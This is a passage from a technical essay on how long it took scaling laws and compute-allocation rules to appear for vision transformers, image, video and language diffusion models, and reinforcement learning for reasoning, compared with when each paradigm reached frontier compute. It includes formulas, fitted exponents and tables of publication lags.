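The three-month delay in the last row may have mattered, because the SoViT rule suggests that ViT-22B was much too large for its compute budget. Extended to that budget, the rule gives a model of only about 1.2 billion parameters, trained on roughly 200 billion images. This is a rough extrapolation, and the rule assumes an unlimited supply of new images, whereas Google had about 4 billion.

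A scaling law also can't predict every problem at a larger scale. Training became unstable at around 8 billion parameters, four times the size of the largest model in Zhai's study, and Djolonga and colleagues had to change the attention mechanism to fix it. With the network frozen, the finished model scored 89.5% on ImageNet, compared with 89.3% for a vision transformer less than a fifth of its size. This small gain fits the idea of an error floor, though accuracy on ObjectNet, a harder test, still rose from 71.5% to 74.3%.

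### At the frontier as a component

Vision transformers have since reached the frontier as parts of other systems. In these systems, a vision transformer turns a picture into vectors, which a language model uses alongside the vectors for words. Google's PaLI, from 2022, contains a vision transformer with 4 billion parameters. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, at one time the largest models in its database, both accept input other than text, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how GPT-4 processes images. Meta's July 2024 report on Llama 3 describes connecting a vision transformer to language models of up to 405 billion parameters.

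Counting the whole system's compute would put vision transformers at the frontier in July 2024, or earlier if GPT-4 contains one. But the vision transformer's share of that compute is tiny. SoViT-400m took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP to train, roughly 0.1% of the estimate for GPT-4. If only the component's own compute counted, a paradigm could be part of every leading system and still never reach frontier scale.

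Using Llama 3 instead of ViT-22B moves the gap for the allocation law from +3 months to −14, which reverses whether the law or frontier scale came first. It is better to base the main date on standalone models and list the component date separately, because the laws above predict how well a vision transformer classifies images, not what a language model will do with the vectors it receives.

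## Diffusion models: an early curve, then years without a rule for spending compute

Diffusion models had their first scaling curve within eight months of their debut, about as quickly as vision transformers had a fitted law. A rule for dividing a compute budget took far longer. The first one for text-to-image models came out in October 2024, two and a half years after diffusion systems had become the best image generators, and a larger study in 2026 got a different result.

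### Learning to remove noise

Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, describe the standard recipe for training a diffusion model and making pictures with it:

1. Take a training picture x₀ and pick a step t at random. At step 1 there is almost no noise, and at the last step there is almost nothing else.
2. Draw random noise ε, with one number for each colour value in the picture, and mix the two: x_t = √a_t × x₀ + √(1 − a_t) × ε. The weight a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises.
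3. Give the network the mixture and the step number, and have it predict ε. The loss is the average squared difference between the prediction and the real noise.
4. To make a new picture, start from pure noise, remove a little of the predicted noise, and repeat until none is left.

Nichol and Dhariwal's models used 4,000 steps, which took several minutes per picture, but the two researchers found that about 100 steps gave nearly the same quality. Newer models mostly use a variant called flow matching, which blends picture and noise along a straight line and predicts the difference between them. Text-to-image models also receive an encoded caption.

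### Why the loss isn't enough

A low loss doesn't guarantee good pictures. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe its content. FID then compares the mean (μ) and covariance (Σ) of these numbers in the two sets:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

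Tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical statistics give a FID of zero, so lower is better.

The measures can diverge widely, as Nichol and Dhariwal found when they trained the same network for 1.5 million steps with two objectives. One directly maximised likelihood, the probability the model assigns to real pictures. The other was a hybrid that mostly used the noise-prediction loss above.

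| Training objective | Negative log-likelihood (bits per colour value) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 3.53 | 40.1 |
| Hybrid | 3.57 | 19.2 |

Lower is better in both columns, so the model with the better likelihood made much worse pictures. Likelihood depends heavily on the last few denoising steps, when the model fills in details too fine to see.

FID has its own weaknesses as a basis for a scaling law. Nichol and Dhariwal found that it fell by about 2 points when they generated 50,000 pictures instead of 10,000. It also depends on the method for removing noise and on the guidance scale, which controls how closely a picture follows its caption. Most later studies therefore fit their main law to the loss and report FID as well.

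### Two possible debuts

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed diffusion models in March 2015 and trained small ones. In June 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel simplified the training objective and set a record FID on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs.

June 2020 is the better starting date for diffusion models. The 2015 models fell well short of the best image generators, while Ho's version matched them and is the one developers scaled up. Starting from 2015 would add 63 months to every lag. July 2019, when Yang Song and Stefano Ermon published a closely related method, is also defensible and would add 11 months.

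### The curve of February 2021

Nichol and Dhariwal of OpenAI published their study eight months after Ho's. They trained four models of different widths on ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and plotted FID and likelihood against training compute. FID followed a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, as a power law would. Likelihood fitted a power law less well, and they suggested that the loss might have an unexpectedly high floor or that the models might be overfitting. They called the results preliminary.

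This is best classed as a trend plot. The paper draws a power law through the FID points as a dashed line, but its text gives no exponent, and the team assumed the floor from the FID of real pictures instead of fitting it. Four models is also the minimum for a scaling study. If the dashed line counts as an equation, the first fitted law dates to the same month.

The curve gave developers a reason to spend more compute on diffusion models but didn't show whether to use it for a larger network or a longer training run.

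### From curves to a rule

In December 2022, William Peebles and Saining Xie built diffusion models with a transformer in place of the usual convolutional network. The transformer works on patches, much as a vision transformer does. They trained 12 versions and found that FID fell steadily as the number of operations per image rose. This was another trend plot, 30 months into the paradigm, but the design became the standard one for large image and video generators.

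The first clear fitted law came in April 2024, at 46 months. *On the Scalability of Diffusion based Text to Image Generation* gives functions that use model size, compute or dataset size to predict how well generated images match their captions, but it doesn't show how best to combine the three.

That rule came from Liang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers*. Liang and colleagues submitted the paper on 10 October 2024, 52 months after the debut. (Counting from Peebles and Xie's transformer version would cut this to 22 months.) They used the isoFLOP method at six budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, with 108 million captioned pictures, and got

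best N = 0.0009 × C^0.568

best D = 187 × C^0.432

A model with about 1 billion parameters was then trained with 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, 250 times the largest budget used in the fit, and its loss matched the forecast. FID also followed a power law in compute.

The test is good evidence that the loss is predictable, but weaker evidence for the allocation rule, because it included only one model at the large budget, and a smaller or larger model might have done better.

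### The larger study of 2026

Luma AI revisited the question in August 2026. For *ABRA* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026), it trained six text-to-image models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, using budgets from about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. It trained each model well past its expected optimum, up to 400 image tokens per parameter, and interpolated between checkpoints to compare models at equal compute. The best ratio was about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the 20 Hoffmann found for language models.

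The ratio hardly changed with the budget, so model size and data should grow equally fast. Liang's rule puts more of any new compute into the model. The two fitted equations give these sizes:

| Compute (FLOP) | Liang: best model | Chickering: best model |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 56 million | 77 million |
| 10²¹ | 770 million | 750 million |
| 10²² | 2.8 billion | 2.3 billion |
| 10²⁴ | 39 billion | 23 billion |

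The levels are only roughly comparable, because Liang's team counted text tokens as well as image tokens and used smaller pictures. The exponents, 0.57 and 0.50, are comparable. The difference between them hardly matters at the budgets either team tested, but at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below the overall frontier, it makes one model 70% larger than the other.

Poor tuning may well explain the steeper slope that Liang's team found, judging by a concurrent study from Adobe. In *Chimera*, Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to a different design, a mixture-of-experts model that replaces most of its attention layers with an alternative that needs less compute. They adjusted the learning rate for each model size, and three ways of fitting the image results gave exponents between 0.48 and 0.52. When they repeated the work with one learning rate for every size, the exponent rose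 to between 0.58 and 0.59. Liang's team had also used one learning rate for all the models in their fit, but only retraining those models would settle whether this caused the steeper slope.

The ratio of 200 is less certain than the exponent. Chickering and colleagues fitted their data in several ways, and nearly all gave a ratio between 183 and 202. But those fits all use the same six models, and allowing for noise in the loss measurements widens the range to 180–270. The estimate also rose with resolution in tests on smaller models, from 165 at 256 × 256 pixels to 247 at 768 × 768. For 256 × 256 images, Ge's fitted equation gives a much lower ratio, about 75 tokens per active parameter at 10²² FLOP. Both teams agree that image models need more data than language models of the same size, but they disagree on how much more.

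The answer also changes with the measure of quality. Chickering's team found the best ratio for each of several measures, after choosing the best guidance scale for every model:

| Measure | Best image tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore (match between picture and caption) | 153 |
| FID | 182 |
| Loss | about 200 |
| CMMD (another distance from real pictures) | 294 |

As compute rises, the data should grow faster than the model if the goal is the best FID, but the model should grow faster if the goal is the best CLIPScore or CMMD. A developer therefore has to choose how to judge image quality before working out the best model size.

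Diffusion models may also copy their training images. Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, fitted scaling laws for this copying to models with 7 to 83 million parameters. Larger models could memorise larger training sets, and FID continued to improve after copying had stopped. Those models are far too small to support many conclusions about commercial systems.

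### The cost of borrowing the language rule

Before October 2024, a developer with no diffusion rule could have borrowed Hoffmann's. To see what that would cost, suppose the budget is 10²² FLOP and let r be the number of tokens per parameter. Then D = r × N, and the approximation C = 6 × N × D gives

N = √(C / 6r)

| Rule | Parameters | Image tokens | Pictures shown in training |
|---|---|---|---|
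| Language (r = 20) | 9.1 billion | 180 billion | 180 million |
| Diffusion (r = 200) | 2.9 billion | 580 billion | 560 million |

The last column uses Chickering's format, in which a 512 × 512 pixel picture becomes 1,024 tokens. (The fitted equation gives 2.3 billion parameters instead of 2.9 billion because it includes operations that the approximation leaves out.) Under the borrowed rule, the model is about three times too large and is trained on a third of the data. The finished model also needs about three times as much compute to generate each picture.

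The wasted training compute is harder to estimate. If the best ratio is 200 and the loss depends on model size and data as in Ge's equation, the oversized model needs about 1.5 times as much compute as a model of the best size to reach the same loss. If Ge's lower ratio is right, it needs only about 1.15 times as much.

Chickering and colleagues advise choosing a smaller model and more data when unsure. Doubling the best ratio of data to model size raised the loss by less than 0.5%, while training on too little data did much more damage. They describe the increase as nearly free, but this understates it. On their fitted curve, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 3%, so a 0.5% rise is equivalent to wasting almost a third of the compute.

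*Movie Gen* (2024), Meta's report on its video generator, found that the best model sizes at several compute budgets closely matched the scaling law for the language model Llama 3. Meta attributes the match to the generator's use of the Llama 3 architecture. The result suggests that the ratio of 200 tokens per parameter may not apply to all diffusion models.

### Video laws

Scaling laws for video came soon after Liang's, in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (November 2024). The paper first fitted rules for the best learning rate and batch size, then used them in isoFLOP experiments at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The best model size grew with compute as C^0.41, and a second fit in the supplement gave C^0.43. The models had at most 250 million parameters.

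In December 2024 the Chinese company Tencent released a video generator with 13 billion parameters, a size it chose using scaling laws, according to its report, *HunyuanVideo* (2024). The team fitted laws for images first and then for video. They say their scaling strategy cut the compute needed for a given performance by up to a factor of five.

In 2026, Ge's team found a steeper scaling law for video, with exponents of 0.53 to 0.56. With 100 times as much compute, the best video model is about 12 times larger under this law and 7 times larger under the 2024 one. Ge's team suggests that video needs larger models than images because the network also has to learn how objects and cameras move. Their evidence for the exact exponent is thin, since the 80% interval in one of their three fits runs from 0.47 to 0.80.

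### When diffusion models reached the frontier

Diffusion models took over text-to-image generation in 2022. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April, Google announced Imagen in May, and Stable Diffusion became openly available in August. Measured to April 2022, the field-frontier lag is 22 months. That date is based on the best systems rather than the largest, because Google's Parti, from June 2022, had 20 billion parameters and generated images token by token, without diffusion.

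A narrower task would give an earlier date. In May 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol reported that diffusion models beat generative adversarial networks, the previous leaders, at generating images of a given ImageNet category. Using that date would make the lag 11 months. Text-to-image generation is the fairer test because it is the task developers went on to scale up.

No public evidence shows that any image or video diffusion model has reached the overall frontier. Ge and colleagues report that training Z-Image-Turbo, a strong recent image generator, took the equivalent of about 12,400 days on one Nvidia H100 chip. Assuming the chip runs at 30% of its peak speed, that is roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as GPT-3 and about 1/65 of the estimate for GPT-4.

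Video models are more likely candidates, because a clip contains many more tokens than a picture and the compute used by ordinary attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. HunyuanVideo was the largest open video model at its release, but the developers of the leading closed models, such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, haven't published their training compute, so one of those models could have entered the top ten without the public knowing. Based on public information, the overall frontier lag is more than 77 months.

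The table gives the lags from both debuts and the gap to DALL-E 2, in months.

| Study | Grade | Lag from March 2015 | Lag from June 2020 | Gap, field frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichol and Dhariwal | Trend plot | 71 | 8 | −14 |
| *On the Scalability of Diffusion based Text to Image Generation* | Fitted law | 109 | 46 | +24 |
| Liang and colleagues | Allocation law | 115 | 52 | +30 |
| Chickering and colleagues | Revised allocation law | 137 | 74 | +52 |

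All of these studies appeared before any diffusion model reached the overall frontier. The gap for Liang's law is −25 months or lower, and it will keep falling until a diffusion model enters the top ten.

### Diffusion language models: a second clock

Text needs a different kind of noise, because a word can't be slightly brighter or darker. Masked diffusion hides some tokens and trains the model to fill them in. Uniform diffusion swaps tokens for random ones, and the model has to work out which are wrong and what should replace them. Continuous diffusion first turns tokens into lists of numbers and adds noise to those. All three can revise or fill in many positions at once, whereas an ordinary (autoregressive) language model writes one token after another.

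Jacob Austin and colleagues tried diffusion on text with masked and uniform noise in July 2021, but their models performed well below ordinary language models. A better date for the debut is May 2023, when *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (Gulrajani and Hashimoto, 2023) presented Plaid, a continuous diffusion model that outperformed a small version of GPT-2. The same paper used the isoFLOP method at budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP to fit a law for allocating compute, so the publication lag is zero, or 22 months if counted from Austin's paper.

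This law predates Liang's by 17 months, but it covers text, and developers of image generators could learn little from it about how many images to use. It therefore makes more sense to time the two fields separately. Counting the law for diffusion as a whole would cut the paradigm's allocation lag from 52 months to 35, and the gap to DALL-E 2 from +30 months to +13.

Scaling laws for masked diffusion followed in October 2024, when Shen Nie and colleagues estimated that a masked diffusion model needed about 16 times as much compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss. Nie's group then trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 2.3 trillion tokens. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted a law at nine compute budgets up to 10²¹ FLOP. Under that law, the best use of LLaDA's 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP would have been a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 1.2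 trillion tokens, or 80 tokens per parameter, again well above the rule for autoregressive language models.

The best split of compute between model size and data depends on the kind of noise. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Dimitri von Rütte and colleagues, December 2025) tested several blends of masked and uniform noise, tuning the batch size and learning rate for each. All the blends reached similar losses for the same compute, but uniform noise worked best with a larger model and less data. A uniform-noise model with 10 billion parameters, trained with 10²² FLOP, confirmed the trend. Uniform noise could therefore suit developers who are running out of text.

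*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also compared kinds of noise at compute budgets up to 10²⁰ FLOP, and then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. The model trained with uniform noise scored higher than the masked one on four of six tests.

Continuous noise seems to favour smaller models. In *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026), the best continuous model had 3.4 times fewer parameters than the best autoregressive one for the same compute. It must therefore have trained on about 3.4 times as many tokens, or roughly 12 times as many per parameter. That is close to the tenfold difference Chickering's team found for image models, which also use continuous noise, but the match could be a coincidence.

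The compute penalty may shrink with scale. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that diffusion models' loss fell slightly faster with compute than autoregressive models' loss. Its budgets stopped at 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what LLaDA used, so applying the result at LLaDA's scale requires a large extrapolation. LLaDA used about 1/190 of the compute estimated for GPT-4. Forty-two months after the first allocation law, no diffusion language model with published training compute has come close to the overall frontier.

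## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: at the frontier before a public law

Diffusion models have had scaling laws for years without coming near the overall frontier. Reinforcement learning for reasoning reached the frontier before it had a public scaling law. OpenAI's o1-preview was among the best reasoning systems in the world when it came out in September 2024, and outsiders then waited about a year for an equation that could predict what more of this training would achieve.

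### Learning from checkable answers

OpenAI hasn't published the algorithm behind o1. Many open recipes build on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in February 2024. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, started from a version that works like this:

1. Take a language model that has finished its basic training, give it a mathematics problem, and have it write 16 separate attempts. Each contains up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning, followed by a solution.
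2. Check each final answer with a program. A correct answer earns a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1. Nobody grades the reasoning.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Adjust the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in the other attempts less likely.
5. Repeat with more problems, using the updated model.

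Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is −0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.5 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. Training therefore reinforces rare successes strongly. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the set of useful problems changes as the model improves.

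Reinforcement learning also divides compute differently. In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 chips generated attempts and the other 16 updated the model.

### The two plots that came with o1

The debut was on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and described the stronger o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult exam for American high-school students, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, solved 12%. (Counting from the publication of GRPO would add seven months to every lag in this section but would not change any gap.)

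The announcement included two scatter plots of o1's AIME accuracy, one against training compute and the other against compute used to answer questions. The compute axes were logarithmic and gave no figures for the amount of compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that steady gains in accuracy require exponentially more compute, which the logarithmic axis conceals at first glance.

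An outsider could infer from the plots that accuracy rose smoothly, and that longer training and longer thinking both helped. But the plots gave no units for compute, so nobody could use them to calculate the score for a given compute budget. The left plot counts as a trend plot with a publication lag of zero, because its axis shows compute and OpenAI used it to show the effect of adding more compute.

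OpenAI also wrote that the constraints on scaling this method differ substantially from those on pretraining, but didn't list them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* suggests that one difference is that pretraining uses a fixed collection of text, while OpenAI can generate large amounts of new reasoning for the model to train on.

Seven months later, OpenAI showed a graph with both o1 and its successor o3, which at least allowed comparisons of their relative compute. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, the graph shows that the finished o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, almost certainly counting only the reinforcement learning stage. The earliest version of o1 on the graph used a ten-thousandth as much compute as o3 and scored around 25%. From there to the finished o1, accuracy rose by roughly 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that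 rate, accuracy would pass 100% within two more tenfold increases, so the gains had to slow before then.

### Why the laws for games didn't carry over

Researchers already had scaling laws for reinforcement learning, but these were for agents that play games. In April 2021 Andy Jones published laws for AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns board games by playing against itself. According to Zheng and colleagues, an agent's Elo rating (a measure of skill used in chess) rose predictably with training compute, and the law changed predictably with the size of the game.

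Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman studied single-player games in January 2023. Because average scores don't always rise smoothly, they measured an agent by the minimum compute needed to train an equally good one. This "intrinsic performance" helps with choosing a model's size, but it can't forecast a score because it is an amount of compute.

These laws were little help in predicting o1. The game agents learned from scratch, whereas a reasoning model starts with what it learned in pretraining, so its curve depends on the model it starts from. Elo also has no upper limit, whereas the share of problems a reasoning model solves can't exceed 100%. When Zelin Tan and colleagues later studied language models, they considered intrinsic performance but found no equivalent measure for large language models. Counting Jones's law for this paradigm would give a publication lag of minus 41 months,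 which wouldn't show when anyone could forecast a reasoning model's performance.

### Candidates from the first half of 2025

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 plotted the accuracy of R1-Zero, a version trained without any worked examples of reasoning. Accuracy was about 45% after 2,000 training steps, 55% after 4,000 and 67% after 8,000, so each doubling added 10 to 12 points. A reader could have fitted a line to these points, but DeepSeek didn't. The plot also measured training in steps, which are a poor substitute for compute because the model's answers grew longer during training. Under the dating rules, the plot falls just short of a trend plot.

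Two papers from May 2025 also fall short of a scaling law. *Agent RL Scaling Law*, by Xinji Mai and colleagues, reports that accuracy and the use of computer code both rise with training steps, but this result has the same weakness as DeepSeek's plot. Ganqu Cui and colleagues fitted an equation, but it relates a model's score to its entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, rather than to scale. Entropy may not predict much either. Khatri and colleagues later trained two models whose entropy followed nearly the same path, although one scored much higher throughout on problems from outside the training set.

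After o3's release, an analyst writing for Epoch AI knew of no rigorous scaling-law research on this kind of training. A little-known fitted law may still have appeared before September 2025, so the first lag below is best treated as an upper limit.

### A law across model sizes

Tan and colleagues posted their study in September 2025, about 12.5 months after the debut. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. All the training was on mathematics. Their "test loss" is roughly the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong, and they fitted

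ln L = −k(N) × ln C + E(N), with k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

L is the test loss, C the compute used in reinforcement learning, and N the number of parameters. E(N) sets the height of each model's curve. The slope k(N) measures how fast a model learns. The slope rises with model size but levels off at K, and N₀ is the size at which the slope is half of K.

The team fitted the law to models of up to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn, with good accuracy. One of their fits gave K = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion, which implies these rates:

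| Parameters | Slope | Fall in loss when compute doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.044 | 3% |
| 14 billion | 0.068 | 5% |
| 32 billion | 0.098 | 7% |
| 72 billion | 0.122 | 8% |
| No limit | 0.152 | 10% |

A larger model gets more from each doubling, but the advantage shrinks. This fitted law doesn't show how to allocate a budget, because the slope alone doesn't give the best model size and the equation leaves out the compute used for pretraining.

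The straight line may also describe only part of the trend. In an appendix, Tan's team fitted an S-shaped curve that allows for slow progress at the start and a floor at the end. When fitted to the first 30% of each run, the curve closely predicted the rest. Predicting the largest model's results from those of smaller models was harder, since the team had to set two of the constants from the largest model's own results.

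Two other findings affect how useful the law is. Up to a point, repeating good problems worked nearly as well as adding new ones, so a shortage of problems need not stop training immediately. But the gains were mostly limited to mathematics. Results on programming and science hardly changed, and the 14-billion-parameter models got worse at logic puzzles.

The published version of the study cites work from 2026, so the team revised it after first posting it and may have added the law then. If so, the first fitted law is the one below, which appeared only about two weeks after the first posting.

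### A sigmoid, and a run of 100,000 GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, posted their study in October 2025, 13 months after the debut. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. For a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, they fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate, the average share of attempts that are correct, and C is compute in GPU-hours. The other letters are constants:

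- R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited compute.
- M is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is. A larger B means that the model covers the middle of the curve with less extra compute.

They measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts at each problem. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because early progress doesn't follow the curve.

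The points on each curve come from checkpoints of a single run, which is often a weakness. It matters less here than in Kaplan's study because the learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run is close to what a shorter run would have produced.

For the main test, the team trained a model with 8 billion parameters, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The fit gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and M = 10,909, and the later results closely followed the forecast. The constants also give the share of the total gain the model had made at each stage.

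| GPU-hours | Share of total gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 200,000 | 99% |

The test was less demanding than doubling such a large run might suggest, because the model had already made 93% of its gain when the forecast began. The second 50,000 hours could add at most 0.03 to the pass rate, and the ceiling varied by about 0.02 between repeated runs.

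The test did rule out one serious alternative, though. A power law fitted to the same part of the run predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours changed that forecast to 0.74, while the sigmoid gave 0.645 with or without them. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a curve to the first 16,000 hours of a run with Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, and it remained accurate up to 45,000 hours. This was a somewhat harder test, because the model still had about 10% of its gain to make after the fitted hours.

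### What moved the ceiling and what moved the speed

The fitted constants distinguish changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only get the model there sooner. A developer needs this distinction to judge whether a change is worth making. Each of the lower rows gives results for the standard recipe, which the team named ScaleRL, with one part changed.

| Run | Ceiling (A) | Midpoint (M, GPU-hours) |
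|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 attempts per update instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Larger batches and longer attempts raised the performance ceiling but took more than four times as long to reach the midpoint, so both changes would have looked like mistakes in a short trial. The larger model had the highest ceiling by far, and it surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

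Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer also raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because the chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the model otherwise calculate slightly different probabilities. Two newer loss functions, CISPO and GSPO, had much higher ceilings than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO.

Most other choices mainly changed the speed, including how to average the loss over attempts, how to rescale the rewards, and whether to penalise long answers. The same was true of a streaming setup, which cut idle time by sending each update to the chips that generate attempts straight away instead of waiting for a whole round to finish.

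However, a change that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe may do little for the ceiling of a good one. When the team removed the improvements from the finished recipe one at a time, the ceiling hardly changed, even when they put DAPO back. The version with DAPO had an exponent B of 1.77, compared with 2.01 for the full recipe, so the main effect was on speed.

Like Tan's equation, the sigmoid is fitted to measured results and does not show how best to allocate compute. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work how to divide it among pretraining, model size and reinforcement learning.

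### Laws and tests in 2026

The first candidate for an allocation law, *IsoCompute Playbook* by Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues, came in March 2026, 18 months after the debut. It covers how best to allocate compute for sampling, including how many attempts to make at each problem. Khatri and colleagues had tried between 8 and 32 attempts per problem, with the total per batch held constant, and found almost no difference. They suspected that the choice would matter more in much larger batches. Even a good rule for sampling leaves out model size, which is the main thing Hoffmann's rule is used to set.

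In April 2026 Meta reported results in a different form for its Muse Spark model, whose training scores rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. In July, Jingyan Shen and colleagues related the returns from reinforcement learning to the basic training before it, a relationship that neither of the 2025 laws covered.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a straight line with a sigmoid. The two must eventually diverge, because only the sigmoid has a ceiling. The team, from the University of California, Berkeley, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twice, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 programming ones. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which brought total compute to nearly twice that of the first 200 steps.

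Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, and a little algebra shows why. Near the midpoint, the sigmoid is almost a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

share of gain ≈ 1/2 + (B/4) × ln(C/M)

With B = 1.70, the two give these values:

| Compute | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| At the midpoint | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times the midpoint | 76% | 79% |
| 4 times | 91% | 109% |
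| 10 times | 98% | 148% |

A developer who stops at twice the midpoint could easily miss the difference in noisy results. At ten times the midpoint, the line predicts almost 50% more improvement than the model can achieve. Cheng and colleagues also derived both curves from a simplified theory in which training makes a model more likely to choose strategies that work. Each curve is a good approximation over a limited range, so a close fit on its own is poor evidence for or against a ceiling.

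In the later steps, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on both subjects levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts up to about twice the compute were reliable for mathematics and for the average score, but less reliable for programming and planning, where results were noisier. This was a harder test than those by Khatri's and Tan's teams, which both used problems like those in the training set. It was probably also a fairer one for outsiders, who usually care about tasks the developer didn't train on.

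These curves also describe only how often a model succeeds on one attempt. In the same experiments, training often raised that rate while lowering the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, the single-attempt rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved at least once also rose, from 34% to 51%. A law for single-attempt success is therefore little help in predicting success over many attempts, which matters if someone can run the model many times and check the results.

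### Games again

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's study of game agents, by Zheng and colleagues, supplied what the older game laws lacked: forecasts of performance, tested on larger runs. To get ratings for single-player games, they had every pair of agents play the same set of levels and counted the higher score as a win. In the game Starpilot, the rating followed

Elo = 241 × log₁₀(C) − 3,186

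so an agent trained with ten times as much compute should win about 80% of the time. The law for Craftax, a more complicated survival game, was similar. Average game scores extrapolated much worse than the ratings did.

For runs with ten times the compute of the largest runs in the fit, the predicted win rates were off by about 6 percentage points. For runs with a hundred times the compute, the predictions were about 11 points too high in both games. This is a much longer extrapolation than in any of the language model tests above, though these runs were far smaller, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP.

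The study also gives an allocation law, in which the best model size, measured in operations per frame of the game, grew with compute C as C^0.44 in Starpilot and C^0.43 in Craftax. At ten times the compute, the law's predicted size was 31% too large in Starpilot and within 3% of the best size in Craftax, and both sizes performed close to the best available.

But the best model size didn't always grow with compute. In Craftax, a larger model did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think this is because the agents first learned to fight enemies, then dropped that skill while learning to enter a dungeon, which is worth more points. Replacing a skill needs less capacity than adding one. They conclude that some games may not have a scaling law. The same could be true of language models that learn many tasks at once, but this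 is an untested guess.

### When reinforcement learning reached the frontier

Judged by reasoning performance, the paradigm reached the frontier at its debut, so the frontier lag is zero. The total-compute rule probably also gives zero, because o1 needed a large base model, but this is an inference because OpenAI didn't name that model. The paradigm had come at least close to the top ten by April 2025, when Nvidia released Llama-Nemotron Ultra. That model is derived from the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Epoch AI puts at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the estimate for GPT-4. Using the April 2025 date would make the frontier lag 7 months.

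Counting only the reinforcement learning stage gives a very different picture. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's took 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 3.75% of the compute for its basic training. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, that is about

100,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 10²³ FLOP

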